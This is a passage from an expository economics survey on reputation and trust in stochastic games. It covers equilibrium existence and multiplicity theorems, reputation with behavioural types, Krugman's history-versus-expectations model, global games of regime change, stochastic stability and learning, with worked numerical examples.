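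In Li and colleagues' example, an employee with a restricted say earns 0.4 and the company 0.8. Both would want to start the relationship afresh, which would give the employee at least 1 and the company more than 1. Full control by the employee would last, because any change would make the employee worse off. But an employee who expected a fresh start would no longer fear losing influence, so the company would need a different plan.

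Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2021), in *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting*, study a client who does not know whether an expert is capable. Only a capable expert can produce a success, so one success proves that the expert is capable. This tempts a capable expert to take on risky projects that are bad for the client. If the client would lose by hiring an expert who takes every such risk, and a proven expert can always expect some further work, then the client never hires the expert, even if the expert is almost certainly capable.

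The relationship can work only if the two can agree to end it after the expert has proved capable, when it is worth most to both. If they could renegotiate at that point, they would stay together, and the client would have no reason to hire the expert to begin with. Deb and colleagues use this to explain why term limits, which remove even proven politicians, can improve policy.

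## Theorems on existence, number and the effect of the starting state

The proofs for the models described so far depend on particular payoffs and rules. A few theorems cover much wider classes of games. They establish when a Markov perfect equilibrium exists, when there are only finitely many, and when the starting level of trust or reputation cannot matter in the long run.

### Existence with finitely many levels

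Fink (1964) proved in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* that every stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Markov perfect equilibrium if all players discount the future and may choose their actions at random.

The proof begins with an arbitrary plan for every player and finds the most each could earn against the others' plans. The value of being in a state must equal the largest possible sum of the current payoff and the discounted value of the next state. These values can be found by starting from any guess and recalculating that maximum repeatedly. If two guesses differ by at most 1, they differ by at most δ after one round and δ² after two, where δ is the discount factor and is less than 1. The difference shrinks towards zero, so each combination of plans determines exactly one set of values, whatever the initial guess.

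With those values, each state becomes a one-period game. A player's best replies form a set without gaps, because any random mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some plan is a best reply to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

A trust game with levels from 0 to 10 therefore always has a Markov perfect equilibrium. The theorem establishes only that an equilibrium exists, and that equilibrium may be permanent defection.

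### When trust can take any value

Fink's existence theorem requires finitely many states, so it does not apply to the many models in which trust can take any value between 0 and 1. No theorem can guarantee that every game with a continuum of states has a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium, in which behaviour depends on the state but not on the date. Levy (2013) constructed a counterexample in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*.

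In Levy's game, a group of players take turns, and the state is an infinite string of digits, each +1 or −1. The first digit drops off every period. The player whose turn it is chooses left or right, and wants to match the next player's choice if the first digit is +1 and to make the opposite choice if it is −1.

The next player's choice depends on the next digit in the same way, and so on along the string, which means that flipping any single digit flips today's choice. Someone who knows the first million digits cannot tell whether the current player will go left or right, because the next digit could reverse the answer. But if a rule is regular enough for its average over many states to make sense, enough initial digits must nearly always determine what it prescribes. So no such rule can be an equilibrium. Levy's full proof also covers random choices, and it shows that there is not even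 an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

This game is very different from an ordinary trust model. If the string stands for a binary number between 0 and 1, dropping a digit doubles the distance between neighbouring states, whereas the trust rules in the worked examples bring neighbouring levels closer together. Levy's result therefore gives no reason to think that ordinary trust games lack equilibria, and the shared-trust example has many. But existence cannot be taken for granted when the level of trust is continuous, so a paper with such a model has to construct an equilibrium or show that its game meets the conditions of a more specific theorem.

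Fink notes that the proof also works for an infinite list of states if payoffs stay within fixed limits, which partly solves the problem. Suppose two partners can only cooperate or defect, and trust starts at 0.5. Under the rules of the shared-trust example, trust will be 0.55 or 0.35 next period, then 0.595, 0.385, 0.415 or 0.245, and so on. All the levels that could occur can be put on such a list, so an equilibrium exists for this starting level.

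The difficulty arises when one equilibrium must cover all starting levels, as comparing basins requires. If pairs starting at 0.5 and 0.51 were in separate equilibria, they could end up at different levels merely because they had different expectations. The method also fails if partners can invest any amount, as in Pant and Yu's model, because trust can then reach a range of levels in a single period. Rounding trust to a grid makes Fink's theorem apply again, but an equilibrium on every grid does not guarantee one in the continuous game.

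### How noise helps

In Levy's first game, the state changes without randomness. In many economic models, the next state is random and spread over a range, and earlier work had shown that such games have approximate equilibria. Levy published a second example meant to show that they need not have exact ones, but Andrew McLennan found a serious error in it. *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) explains the error and presents a new example by Levy that confirms the original claim.

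The new game has eight players and a state that moves at random from 0 towards 1. The payoffs depend on the state through a function that can be continuous but is very jagged, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion. Levy and McLennan show that, whatever the discount factor, this game has no exact Markov perfect equilibrium that is independent of the date.

*Noisy Stochastic Games* (Duggan, 2012) proves that an equilibrium exists if the state includes noise that varies continuously and that the previous state and actions do not directly affect. Randomness in the state does not guarantee this by itself. In a trust game, the noise could be a random cost of cooperation that both partners see before they choose.

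Noise in the costs solves a problem in the fixed-point argument, which may require a level of trust to have a value that no equilibrium gives. Suppose that, at some level of trust, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each partner, mutual defection is worth 1, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The one-period game then has three equilibria: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and one in which each partner cooperates with probability one half, which is worth 1.5. If the argument requires a value of 2, none of them gives it. With noise, the partners can cooperate for half of the possible costs and defect for the other half, which gives an average value of 2 before anyone knows the cost.

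*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013) uses this kind of averaging to give a short proof of a more general theorem, in which the distribution of the shock may depend on certain features of the previous period, such as whether a firm entered or left the market. The theorem requires the next state to be spread over a range. A trust model with finitely many actions meets these conditions if random disturbances affect both trust and the cost of cooperation, but not if trust follows a deterministic rule and only the cost is random.

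### Why the number is usually finite

Haller and Lagunoff (1999), in *Genericity and Markovian Behavior in Stochastic Games*, proved that almost all games with finitely many states and actions have only finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, whatever the discount factors. For example, a game with two partners, two actions each and whole-number trust levels from 0 to 10 has 88 payoffs, one for each partner, trust level and pair of actions. "Almost all" means that the games with infinitely many such equilibria have zero volume in the 88-dimensional space of possible payoffs.

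*A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2010) gives another proof, which starts from the conditions that an equilibrium must satisfy. If a player randomises between two actions, they must be equally good for that player. This gives as many equations as there are unknown probabilities. Such a system normally has isolated solutions, just as two lines in a plane cross at one point unless they are parallel.

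The value of each action depends on future behaviour, which depends on the same probabilities. Doraszelski and Escobar avoid this complication by holding future behaviour fixed. The payoffs of a single period then determine the total payoffs in each state through a linear formula that can be inverted. Small changes in the period payoffs can therefore shift the equations in every direction, so the equivalent of parallel lines almost never occurs. When it does not occur, every equilibrium is isolated. The number of equilibria must then be finite, because infinitely many would have to accumulate at some limit, which would itself be an equilibrium and not isolated.

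This approach also shows that in almost all games, a slight change in the payoffs changes every equilibrium only slightly. Doraszelski and Escobar add, citing 2004 work by Jean-Jacques Herings and Ronald Peeters, that the number of equilibria is normally odd.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with a switch, which starts on and goes off permanently when either player defects. With the payoffs from Wolitzky's slides and a discount factor of 0.5, it has three Markov perfect equilibria. In one, the players cooperate as long as the switch is on, and in another they never cooperate. In the third, each player cooperates with 82 per cent probability while the switch is on, so the switch stays on with probability two thirds in each period.

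The switch does not affect payoffs, so Maskin and Tirole would not count it as part of the state. Haller and Lagunoff point out that it would count if a very small number were added to the payoffs after a defection. Grim trigger, which is not a Markov perfect equilibrium of the plain prisoner's dilemma, would then become one. Trust can therefore support a lot of cooperation in a Markov perfect equilibrium even if its direct effect on payoffs is tiny.

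### Why some trust models still have a continuum

Several models in earlier sections have infinitely many equilibria. In the shared-trust example, any threshold from 0.485 to 1 gives an equilibrium. This does not contradict the theorem, because trust in that example can take infinitely many values. If trust came in discrete steps, the number of thresholds would be finite but could still be large, with roughly 50 for steps of 0.01 and roughly 500 for steps of 0.001.

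Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's interval of cutoffs also relies on a continuous state. In addition, the theorem assumes a fixed rule for how the state changes, whereas in their model the rule for updating a reputation depends on what customers expect.

A game with finitely many states can also be one of the rare exceptions. Suppose two players repeat Wolitzky's prisoner's dilemma, and the state is what they did in the last period. Cooperating costs a player 1, whatever the other does, and gives the other player 3. Each player cooperates with probability q if the other defected last time, and with a higher probability p if the other cooperated. Cooperating today therefore raises a player's discounted payoff from tomorrow by 3δ(p − q). If δ is 0.5 and p − q is two thirds, this gain equals the cost of 1, so both players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

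Every value of q from 0 to one third therefore gives an equilibrium. The players cooperate in a share 3q of periods in the long run, so this share can take any value from 0 to 1. The game is an exception to the theorem because its payoffs are the same in all four states. Almost any small change that made the payoffs differ across states would leave only finitely many equilibria.

Doraszelski and Escobar report that equilibria of this type also vanish if each player's payoffs vary slightly each period in ways that only that player can see. An indifferent player has no reason to choose the required probabilities, and even a tiny private reason to prefer one action ends the indifference.

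Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris proved a general result of this kind for games in which players move in turn and can remember only a limited number of past periods. Only Markov equilibria survive small random changes in payoffs, so a grudge cannot last if it is over something that no longer affects anyone's payoff. The oldest event that anyone remembers will soon be forgotten, so it cannot affect later play and could influence today's choice only by breaking a tie. The random changes already break all ties, so the players ignore that event, and the same argument then applies to the next oldest one.

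Alternating-move games, in which each player can change their action only every other period, need a separate theorem, which Haller and Lagunoff proved in a companion paper. More generally, a trust model usually restricts its payoffs, for example by assuming that both partners earn the same amount from trust. A theorem that holds for almost all payoffs does not guarantee that such a model has finitely many equilibria, so its author has to check.

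### When patient players can ignore the starting level

Even when a game has many equilibria, patience can make the starting level of trust irrelevant to what the players can achieve. In the earlier game, trust ranges from 0 to 10, rising by one after mutual cooperation and falling by three after a defection. Suppose each partner earns the current level of trust in each period, minus 2 if they cooperate. Partners at level 10 who always cooperate earn 8 per period. Partners who start at 0 and always cooperate reach level 10 after ten periods, but they earn less until then.

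| Discount factor | Loss from starting at 0 instead of 10, as an average per period |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 |

The loss shrinks towards zero because the ten periods of rebuilding matter less as partners become more patient. Prajit Dutta's 1995 folk theorem applies this idea to stochastic games in general. In Haller and Lagunoff's summary, very patient players can sustain approximately any average payoffs that give each of them more than the worst the others can force on them in the long run. The set of these payoffs must be the same after every history and varied enough to reward or punish each player separately.

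The game with levels from 0 to 10 meets these conditions. Two partners can get from any level to any other by cooperating or defecting together. Either partner can also lower trust to 0 from any level, so the worst that one can do to the other does not depend on where they started. Very patient partners can therefore reach the same set of payoffs from every starting level.

Dutta's theorem is about which payoffs are possible in some equilibrium when strategies can depend on the whole history. The starting level may still matter within any particular equilibrium. Haller and Lagunoff also describe a 1996 result by Dutta that patient players have an efficient equilibrium in Markov strategies if they all rank the states in essentially the same way.

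The shared-trust example shows the same effect. Both partners prefer more trust, and cooperating at every level of trust is an equilibrium once the discount factor is above about 0.968. At 0.98, a pair that starts with no trust can build it up to 1, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends only on the partners' expectations. At 0.95, pairs with trust below 0.485 cannot cooperate whatever they expect, so their history determines the outcome.

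The starting level can keep restricting what players achieve only if at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. Players may be too impatient, as they are at a discount factor of 0.95, or there may be a level that nobody can leave. For example, if a partnership dissolved for good at level 0, one accidental defection at level 3 would end it, and the players could not restore it however patient they were.

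For a similar reason, some reputations cannot recover. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's bad-news case, a firm with a reputation of 0 stays there, however patient it is, because customers expect no investment and never see any. Each customer buys only once, so none has an interest in helping the firm recover.

### What a small chance of a committed firm guarantees

Outside such traps, a patient firm can sometimes overcome a poor reputation by itself. The best-known result is the guarantee for patient firms mentioned at the start, which Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If there is a small chance that the firm is a behavioural type that always makes the effort, a patient firm is guaranteed about its commitment payoff, which is what it would earn if it could bind itself to make the effort. This holds in every Nash equilibrium,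 provided that each customer plays once and sees everything the firm has done.

*Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) gives an example that shows why. A firm chooses high or low effort, and each customer buys an expensive or a cheap version of its product without knowing the current effort. The firm's payoff is first in each cell.

| | Customer buys expensive version | Customer buys cheap version |
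|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A customer buys the expensive version only if high effort is at least 50 per cent likely. The firm's commitment payoff is therefore 2. Without behavioural types, a patient firm could earn any average payoff from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium.

Suppose the firm always makes a high effort. Its reputation is the probability that it is the behavioural type. A customer who buys the cheap version thinks high effort is at most 50 per cent likely, but the next customer sees that the firm made a high effort. Since the behavioural type is certain to make a high effort, Bayes' rule implies that the firm's reputation at least doubles.

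A firm that starts with a reputation of 1 per cent can therefore sell the cheap version at most six times before its reputation passes 50 per cent. After that, every customer buys the expensive version. For a firm that starts at one in a million, the maximum is 19. In the worst case, all the cheap purchases come at the beginning. The table shows the average payoff guaranteed in every equilibrium.

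| Starting reputation | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| One in a million | 1 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A firm can always get 1 by never making the effort, so the guarantee never falls below that. As the firm becomes more patient, its starting reputation matters less, as long as that reputation is not zero.

The guarantee depends on customers seeing the firm's effort even in periods when they do not trust it. Levine and Fudenberg note that the result must change if players do not move at the same time, because customers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) studies a game in which a buyer first decides whether to trust a seller, who then chooses high or low effort. If buyers do not trust the seller, they do not learn what the seller would have done. The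 seller's lowest equilibrium payoff is 0, even if the seller is very patient and has a small chance of being a behavioural type. Other equilibria are much better for the seller, so the outcome again depends on expectations.

### Why a reputation for a fixed type wears off

A good reputation need not be permanent. In 2004, Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied firms whose customers see only imperfect signals of effort, so any result can occur whether or not the firm makes an effort. The payoff guarantee still holds from the beginning of the game. But according to Li and Pei's summary, customers learn the firm's type in the long run, and play converges to an equilibrium of the repeated game without behavioural types.

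Customers cannot expect their own belief about the firm's type to move in a particular direction, because they would already have taken any expected good news into account. A belief with this property must eventually settle. It can settle at an intermediate value only if the news no longer gives customers information about the type, which means they expect an ordinary firm to work just as hard as a behavioural one.

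But customers who expect effort from both types must put a bad result down to bad luck, so they have no reason to react to it. An ordinary firm could then save the cost of effort without losing any business, and it would do so, which contradicts what customers expect. Their belief about an ordinary firm therefore cannot settle at an intermediate value. Nor can they become certain that the firm is the behavioural type, because Bayes' rule does not make people certain of something false. The firm's reputation must therefore fall to zero.

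An ordinary firm can take a long time to lose its reputation. Suppose effort produces a good result 90 per cent of the time and shirking 50 per cent, and customers correctly expect an ordinary firm to make the effort in 80 per cent of periods. The ordinary firm's results are then good 82 per cent of the time. The odds that customers give to the behavioural type shrink by about 3 per cent in a typical period, so the firm's reputation takes around 150 periods to fall from 90 to 10 per cent.

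The starting reputation therefore affects beliefs for a long time, but not permanently. It is less clear what happens after the type becomes known, because the repeated game without behavioural types has many equilibria. Early events could still influence which of them the players reach.

Reputations last in other models because a step in the argument that they disappear fails. In Rohner and colleagues' war trap, group B never learns whether A is civic, because both types of A go to war in the same periods. A civic A doesn't want to act differently when trade is poor, whereas an ordinary firm is always tempted to shirk. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's bad-news case, only bad products can fail, and quality can also change.

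*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) lists other features that can sustain reputations in models: competition between firms, types that change over time, and customers with limited memories.

### Short memories and replaceable politicians

Limited memory can also make a reputation easier to recover. In Pei's model, customers see only how many times a seller shirked in the last K periods. K periods of effort therefore clear the record, so a patient seller can secure about the commitment payoff after any history, not only at the start.

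Since sellers in this model never exploit a good reputation and restore it later, a seller with a clean record shirks in at most one period of the game. Customers who see a clean record can therefore be almost certain that the seller will make the effort, so they buy.

This protects sellers, but customers are guaranteed good service only if K is small. Suppose a customer who trusts the seller gets 1 after effort and −0.7 after shirking, and a customer who does not trust gets 0.7 after effort and 0 after shirking. Trust is then the better choice if the risk of shirking is at most 30 per cent. Customers who see three periods will stop trusting the seller after a single lapse, because one in three exceeds this limit, but customers who see four may overlook it, as in the earlier example with 20 periods.

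In markets and politics, people can often replace someone with a bad record. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, voters see how well a politician performs and can replace the incumbent with a new politician from a large pool. Good politicians always make an effort, while opportunists like being in office but dislike effort. Each voter cares only about the current period.

The following example shows when voters can discipline opportunists. Suppose a politician performs well 90 per cent of the time when making an effort and 50 per cent of the time when shirking, and voters replace any politician after the first bad performance. An opportunist earns 1 per period in office, minus κ if they make an effort, and has a discount factor of 0.9. An opportunist who always makes an effort expects a discounted total of (1 − κ)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Shirking saves κ today but raises the risk of losing office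 by 40 percentage points, so effort is worthwhile if κ is at most about 0.65.

Below this limit, there is an equilibrium in which every politician works in every period. Voters will remove a politician after bad luck because they expect that politician to shirk if kept in office. But Kartik and colleagues prove that other equilibria always exist, and in some of them opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, even in the long run. In these equilibria, voters sometimes replace an incumbent whose record is better than average, because they expect an opportunist with a good record to shirk more than a newcomer would.

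Above the limit, no equilibrium has full effort in every period, but Kartik and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium voters eventually find a good politician and keep them for ever. The first politician therefore has no effect on the long-run outcome. Opportunists shirk, so voters eventually identify them from their results and replace them. Good politicians have some chance of building a record strong enough to survive occasional bad results. The same learning that erodes a reputation in the model by Cripps and colleagues helps voters here.

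When effort is only a small burden, by contrast, the long-run outcome depends on which equilibrium the voters and politicians play. Kartik and colleagues interpret the choice of equilibrium as a matter of political norms.

### The theorems side by side

| Result | Main conditions | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Fink | Finitely many states and actions, discounting | At least one Markov perfect equilibrium exists |
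| Levy; Levy and McLennan | A continuum of states | There may be no Markov perfect equilibrium that is independent of the date, even if the next state is random |
| Duggan; He and Sun | A random next state that includes a shock largely independent of past play | Such an equilibrium exists |
| Haller and Lagunoff; Doraszelski and Escobar | Finitely many states and actions, almost any payoffs | There are finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, but possibly a great many |
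| Dutta (1995) | Very patient players who can reach the same long-run payoffs after every history | The payoffs that some equilibrium can deliver do not depend on the starting level |
| Levine and Fudenberg | A patient firm, a small chance of a behavioural type, effort visible even without trust | The firm earns about its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, from any starting reputation above zero |
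| Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) | A fixed type and imperfect signals of effort | Customers eventually learn the type, so the starting reputation stops affecting their beliefs |
| Pei on short memories | Customers see only recent lapses, and effort pays more when they trust the seller | A patient seller can recover from any record |
| Kartik and colleagues | Voters can replace politicians, who may be good or opportunistic | Full effort is possible from the start, or every equilibrium eventually reaches it, but never both |

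## How expectations, chance and learning choose the long-run level

In the shared-trust example, a pair with trust of 0.3 could not cooperate whatever the partners expected, while trust of 0.6 could rise or fall depending on their expectations. For several other settings, economists have worked out how much the outcome depends on the starting state and what else it depends on.

### When expectations can overrule history

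Krugman's *History versus Expectations* (1991) studies a country whose workers choose between two industries. The first pays a wage of 1. The second pays 1 + β(L − L*), where L is the share of workers it employs, L* is the share at which the two wages are equal, and β measures how much each worker gains from the presence of others. In the long run everybody works in the same industry, but it could be either one.

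If workers simply drifted towards the higher current wage, L* would be a threshold, and history would decide. If moving were free, history would not matter at all, because everybody would go wherever they expected the others to go. Krugman therefore makes moving costly, and more so the faster people move. Let q be the value to a worker of being in the second industry instead of the first, counting all future wage differences and discounting them at an interest rate r. Then

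change in L per unit of time = γq,

change in q per unit of time = rq − β(L − L*).

In the first equation, workers move until the cost of moving equals q, and γ measures how quickly the economy adjusts. In the second, a place in the better industry is an asset whose return, rq, must equal the current wage difference plus any rise in the asset's value.

Writing x for L − L* and combining the two equations gives x″ − rx′ + βγx = 0. The solutions grow at the rates

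(r ± √(r² − 4βγ))/2.

If r² is greater than 4βγ, both rates are positive real numbers. An economy that starts below L* then moves steadily to the first industry, and one that starts above it moves to the second. If r² is less than 4βγ, the rates are complex numbers, so solutions swing back and forth across L* by growing amounts. A path that ends with everybody in the second industry can then begin below L*. Either outcome is possible from a range of starting points around L*, which Krugman calls the overlap.

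Expectations can decide the outcome only if people are patient enough (low r), depend on each other strongly enough (high β) and can adjust quickly enough (high γ). Impatient people care little about what others will do later. If adjustment is slow, wages stay near their current level for a long time, so people base their choices on current wages.

Krugman's 1989 working paper, *History vs. Expectations*, sets r = 0.1, β = 1 and L* = 0.5 in a numerical example, so the overlap exists if γ is above 0.0025. Solving the equations gives the overlap's width.

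| Speed of adjustment, γ | Starting shares from which either outcome is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 or less | None |
| 0.005 | 47 to 53 per cent |
| 0.01 | 35 to 65 per cent |
| 0.02 | 16 to 84 per cent |
| Above about 0.03 | All |

Greater patience also widens the range in which expectations matter in the shared-trust example.

In Krugman's model, early movers join an industry that still pays less because moving will cost more once the rush has begun. If moving always cost the same and the industry grew only gradually, each worker would wait until it paid better, and nobody would start. Adserà and Ray (1998), in *History and Coordination Failure*, re-examine the general view that such multiple outcomes arise fundamentally from the benefits of being where others are. In Krugman's model, at least, multiple outcomes also require the rising cost of moving.

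Inside the overlap, the theory predicts very little. The economy may go directly to either end or swing between them for a while first. Workers may stay in the worse-paid industry because they all expect others to move there at some unknown date. Krugman finds most stories of this last kind "fairly silly", but the model does not rule them out.

### Shocks that leave one equilibrium

This freedom disappears if conditions keep changing. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) uses a similar economy, in which workers can switch industries at no cost but only when a random opportunity arrives. Without shocks, either industry can again win from a range of starting points. Frankel and Pauzner then let the relative productivity of the two industries follow a Brownian motion, which moves randomly and continuously.

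Their example is a choice between cottage production and manufacturing, which uses more oil. Suppose that at an oil price of $1,000 a barrel, cottage production is the better choice whatever other workers do. At $999, a worker knows that the price could easily pass $1,000 before the next chance to switch, and that others would then leave manufacturing, so cottage production is the better choice at $999 too. As in Levin's model of group reputations, this reasoning can be repeated step by step, here downwards from $1,000 and upwards from a price so low that manufacturing is always better.

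The reasoning rules out self-fulfilling expectations. In a middle range of prices, say from $10 to $50, workers join whichever industry is already large enough, so history determines the outcome even though the equilibrium is unique.

In a simple case, shocks replace a wide overlap with a single threshold. Suppose the second industry pays L − h more than the first, where h is a handicap, and workers' discount rate equals the rate at which they get chances to switch. Frankel and Pauzner's formulas give these results.

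| Handicap, h | Fixed conditions: either industry can win if L is | Very small shocks: the second industry wins if L is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 to 60 per cent | Above 20 per cent |
| 0.5 | 25 to 75 per cent | Above 50 per cent |
| 0.6 | 40 to 90 per cent | Above 80 per cent |

With small shocks, the starting share has no influence if the handicap h is below one third or above two thirds. As in Levin's model, the effect of history is temporary, because h keeps changing and eventually leaves the middle range.

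History matters even less when people can switch often. If chances to switch come ten times as often, the starting share matters only for handicaps between about 0.48 and 0.52. In the limit, workers ignore the starting share and choose the industry that would pay more on average if every value of L were equally likely.

This works only if the shocks can make either choice best regardless of what others do, even if that is very unlikely to happen soon. The shocks must also be frequent, and their current value must carry information about the near future. The first requirement is hard to meet in the shared-trust example because cooperating alone achieves nothing, so the cost of cooperating would sometimes have to be negative. This could happen if an outsider occasionally paid both partners more than cooperating costs them.

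Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge another difficulty. Workers no longer have to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind, but they have to make complicated calculations, trust others to make them, and agree on how the shocks behave.

### Private doubts about a regime

Uncertainty can also select an equilibrium when each person has slightly different information about current conditions. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced games of this kind, called global games, in 1993. The standard example is a revolt, and *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) turns that example into a statistical model of coups.

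Suppose a revolt succeeds if the share of citizens who join exceeds the regime's strength, θ. A citizen gets a payoff of 1 from joining a successful revolt and −c from joining a failed one. If everybody knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which all citizens join and another in which none do.

Now give each citizen a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. Only one equilibrium remains, in which citizens join if their estimate is below a cutoff. A citizen whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff does not know whether most others have higher or lower estimates, so to this citizen every share of participants from 0 to 100 per cent is about equally likely. The revolt then succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and joining breaks even if 1 − θ = θc. The cutoff is therefore

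θ = 1/(1 + c).

*Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (Luo, 2025) repeats this game and adds reputation. A regime that survives a revolt can punish the participants, though this lowers its own payoff, and a successful revolt ends the game. Each generation of citizens acts once, and the regime's strength varies a little from period to period. Citizens think the regime may be a behavioural type that always punishes at a fixed level.

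If citizens know θ exactly, reputation does not select among a continuum of Markov equilibria, which give the regime widely different payoffs. Private estimates of θ without reputation do select an equilibrium, but a disastrous one for the regime. If citizens know that the regime is ordinary, then in a Markov equilibrium punishing today cannot change what they do tomorrow, so the regime never punishes. With c at 0, the cutoff is 1 and nearly everybody revolts.

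With both ingredients, and if survival is worth more to the regime than the cost of punishing, Luo finds a single Markov equilibrium, in which an ordinary regime always punishes as the behavioural type would. Suppose the regime's strength is always close to 0.6, ruling earns it 1 per period, punishing costs it 0.2, and its discount factor is 0.9. If the punishment costs participants 1, the cutoff is 0.5, so the regime nearly always survives, and its future is worth about 8. If it failed to punish, citizens would know that it was ordinary and would overthrow it almost at once. It would save 0.2 but lose a future worth about 7.2 after discounting. If the punishment cost participants only 0.5, the cutoff would rise to 0.67, above the regime's strength, and the regime would soon fall despite its reputation.

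A patient regime's starting reputation, meaning the chance that it is the behavioural type, therefore matters only if it is zero. One lapse would reduce the regime's reputation to zero for ever. This result depends on the Markov restriction. Without it, there can be equilibria in which citizens later reward a regime for having shown that it is ordinary.

### Leaders whom everybody can see

A group may also escape its past because one person changes what everybody expects. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) models a society in which each person lives for two periods and deals with one person from the previous generation and one from the next. Everyone wants to cooperate if the others do. Some people are prominent, meaning that all later generations can see what they did.

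This example uses made-up numbers to show why visibility matters. Suppose that cooperating is worthwhile if the weighted chance that the other two people cooperate is at least 60 per cent. If the previous generation has a weight of 70 per cent and is known to have cheated, that chance is at most 30 per cent, so each generation cheats because the one before it did.

If the next generation has a weight of 70 per cent instead, expecting it to cooperate could be enough to sustain cooperation. But if the next person sees an ordinary person's conduct correctly only 80 per cent of the time, an ordinary person who cooperates has only a 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, chance of cooperation in return, and therefore cheats. A prominent person knows that the next generation will certainly see the act, so the chance stays at 70 per cent and the prominent person cooperates. People born later also know that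 the prominent person cooperated, so they have a reason to treat an isolated sign of cheating as a mistake.

Acemoglu and Jackson's 2011 working paper also distinguishes extreme cases, in which history settles the norm, from intermediate cases, in which prominent people can overturn low cooperation. In the intermediate cases, high cooperation tends to decline and low cooperation tends to recover even without a leader, so the starting norm's effect is persistent but not permanent. *The power of leadership in changing social norms in heterogeneous societies* (Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval, 2026) reports an experiment in which leaders appointed from outside moved groups to a more efficient norm.

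Public policies can have the same role as a leader. VoxEU's *How cooperation evolves*, a column about the paper, gives the example of an amnesty for past bad behaviour. The amnesty works only if people widely understand and believe it, because its purpose is to change what they expect of each other.

### Counting accidents

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, assumed that people occasionally make mistakes and asked where a population spends most of its time as mistakes become very rare. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time spent there does not shrink to zero.

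We can find such outcomes by counting the mistakes needed to get from each resting point to another. Suppose that 100 people choose between cooperating and defecting, and that cooperating is the better choice if more than a third of the others cooperate. About 34 simultaneous mistakes would move the group from universal defection to cooperation, but moving it back would take about 67. So when mistakes are rare, the group cooperates nearly all the time, however it started.

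The same method works for shocks to trust. In the shared-trust example, suppose both partners cooperate when trust is at least 0.55 and defect when it is lower. Each period has a small probability ε of a breakdown, which lowers trust from T to 0.7T whatever the partners do, and the same probability of a windfall, which raises trust to 0.9T + 0.1.

One breakdown lowers a pair's trust from full to 0.7, and the partners keep cooperating. A second lowers it to 0.49 if it follows immediately, and to below 0.55 if it comes within four periods of the first. By the fifth period, trust has recovered enough to survive a second breakdown. The chance of two breakdowns this close together is about 4ε² per period.

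A pair with no trust needs eight windfalls to reach 0.57. Because trust decays in any period without a windfall, the eight must come in a row or with a single one-period gap after the first. The combined chance of these two sequences is about 2ε⁸ per period. When ε is 0.001, high trust lasts about 250,000 periods on average, and low trust lasts about 5 × 10²³. Low trust is therefore the only stochastically stable level.

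Other equilibrium thresholds give the same answer.

| Partners cooperate from | Breakdowns needed to leave full trust | Windfalls needed to leave zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.485 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 14 |

Trust falls faster than it rises in this example, which makes the low level much harder to leave.

This conclusion hardly matters for a single pair of partners. If a period is a day, a high-trust spell lasts almost 700 years when ε is 0.001 and about seven years when it is 0.01. In the first case, a pair that starts with full trust and lasts ten years has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of losing that trust, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the pair's starting level of trust.

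Falls from full to low trust can matter in a large population. Among 10,000 pairs with full trust, about 15 would fall to low trust each year at ε = 0.001, and almost none would ever recover. The share of pairs with high trust would slowly shrink unless new pairs replaced the old ones.

The counting method also depends on the two kinds of accident being similarly rare. If breakdowns still had a probability of 0.001 but windfalls came in 30 per cent of periods, a pair with no trust would take about 22,000 periods on average to recover. Pairs that followed the same rule would then have high trust more than 90 per cent of the time.

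### Learning which equilibrium to play

Random shocks to the level of trust favour whichever level is harder to leave. Players' own experiments can instead favour whichever equilibrium gives higher payoffs. Wang and Wu (2026) prove a result of this kind for games with finitely many states and actions in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*.

Their players learn in long rounds, and every round starts the game afresh. Each player has a belief about how the others behave in every state and plays almost the best reply to it, with a little randomness. At the end of a round, players sometimes test their beliefs against what they have seen. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability

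ξ^f(V),

where ξ is a small number, V is the player's discounted payoff and f is an increasing function that the designer of the learning rule chooses. Players who do well therefore rarely experiment.

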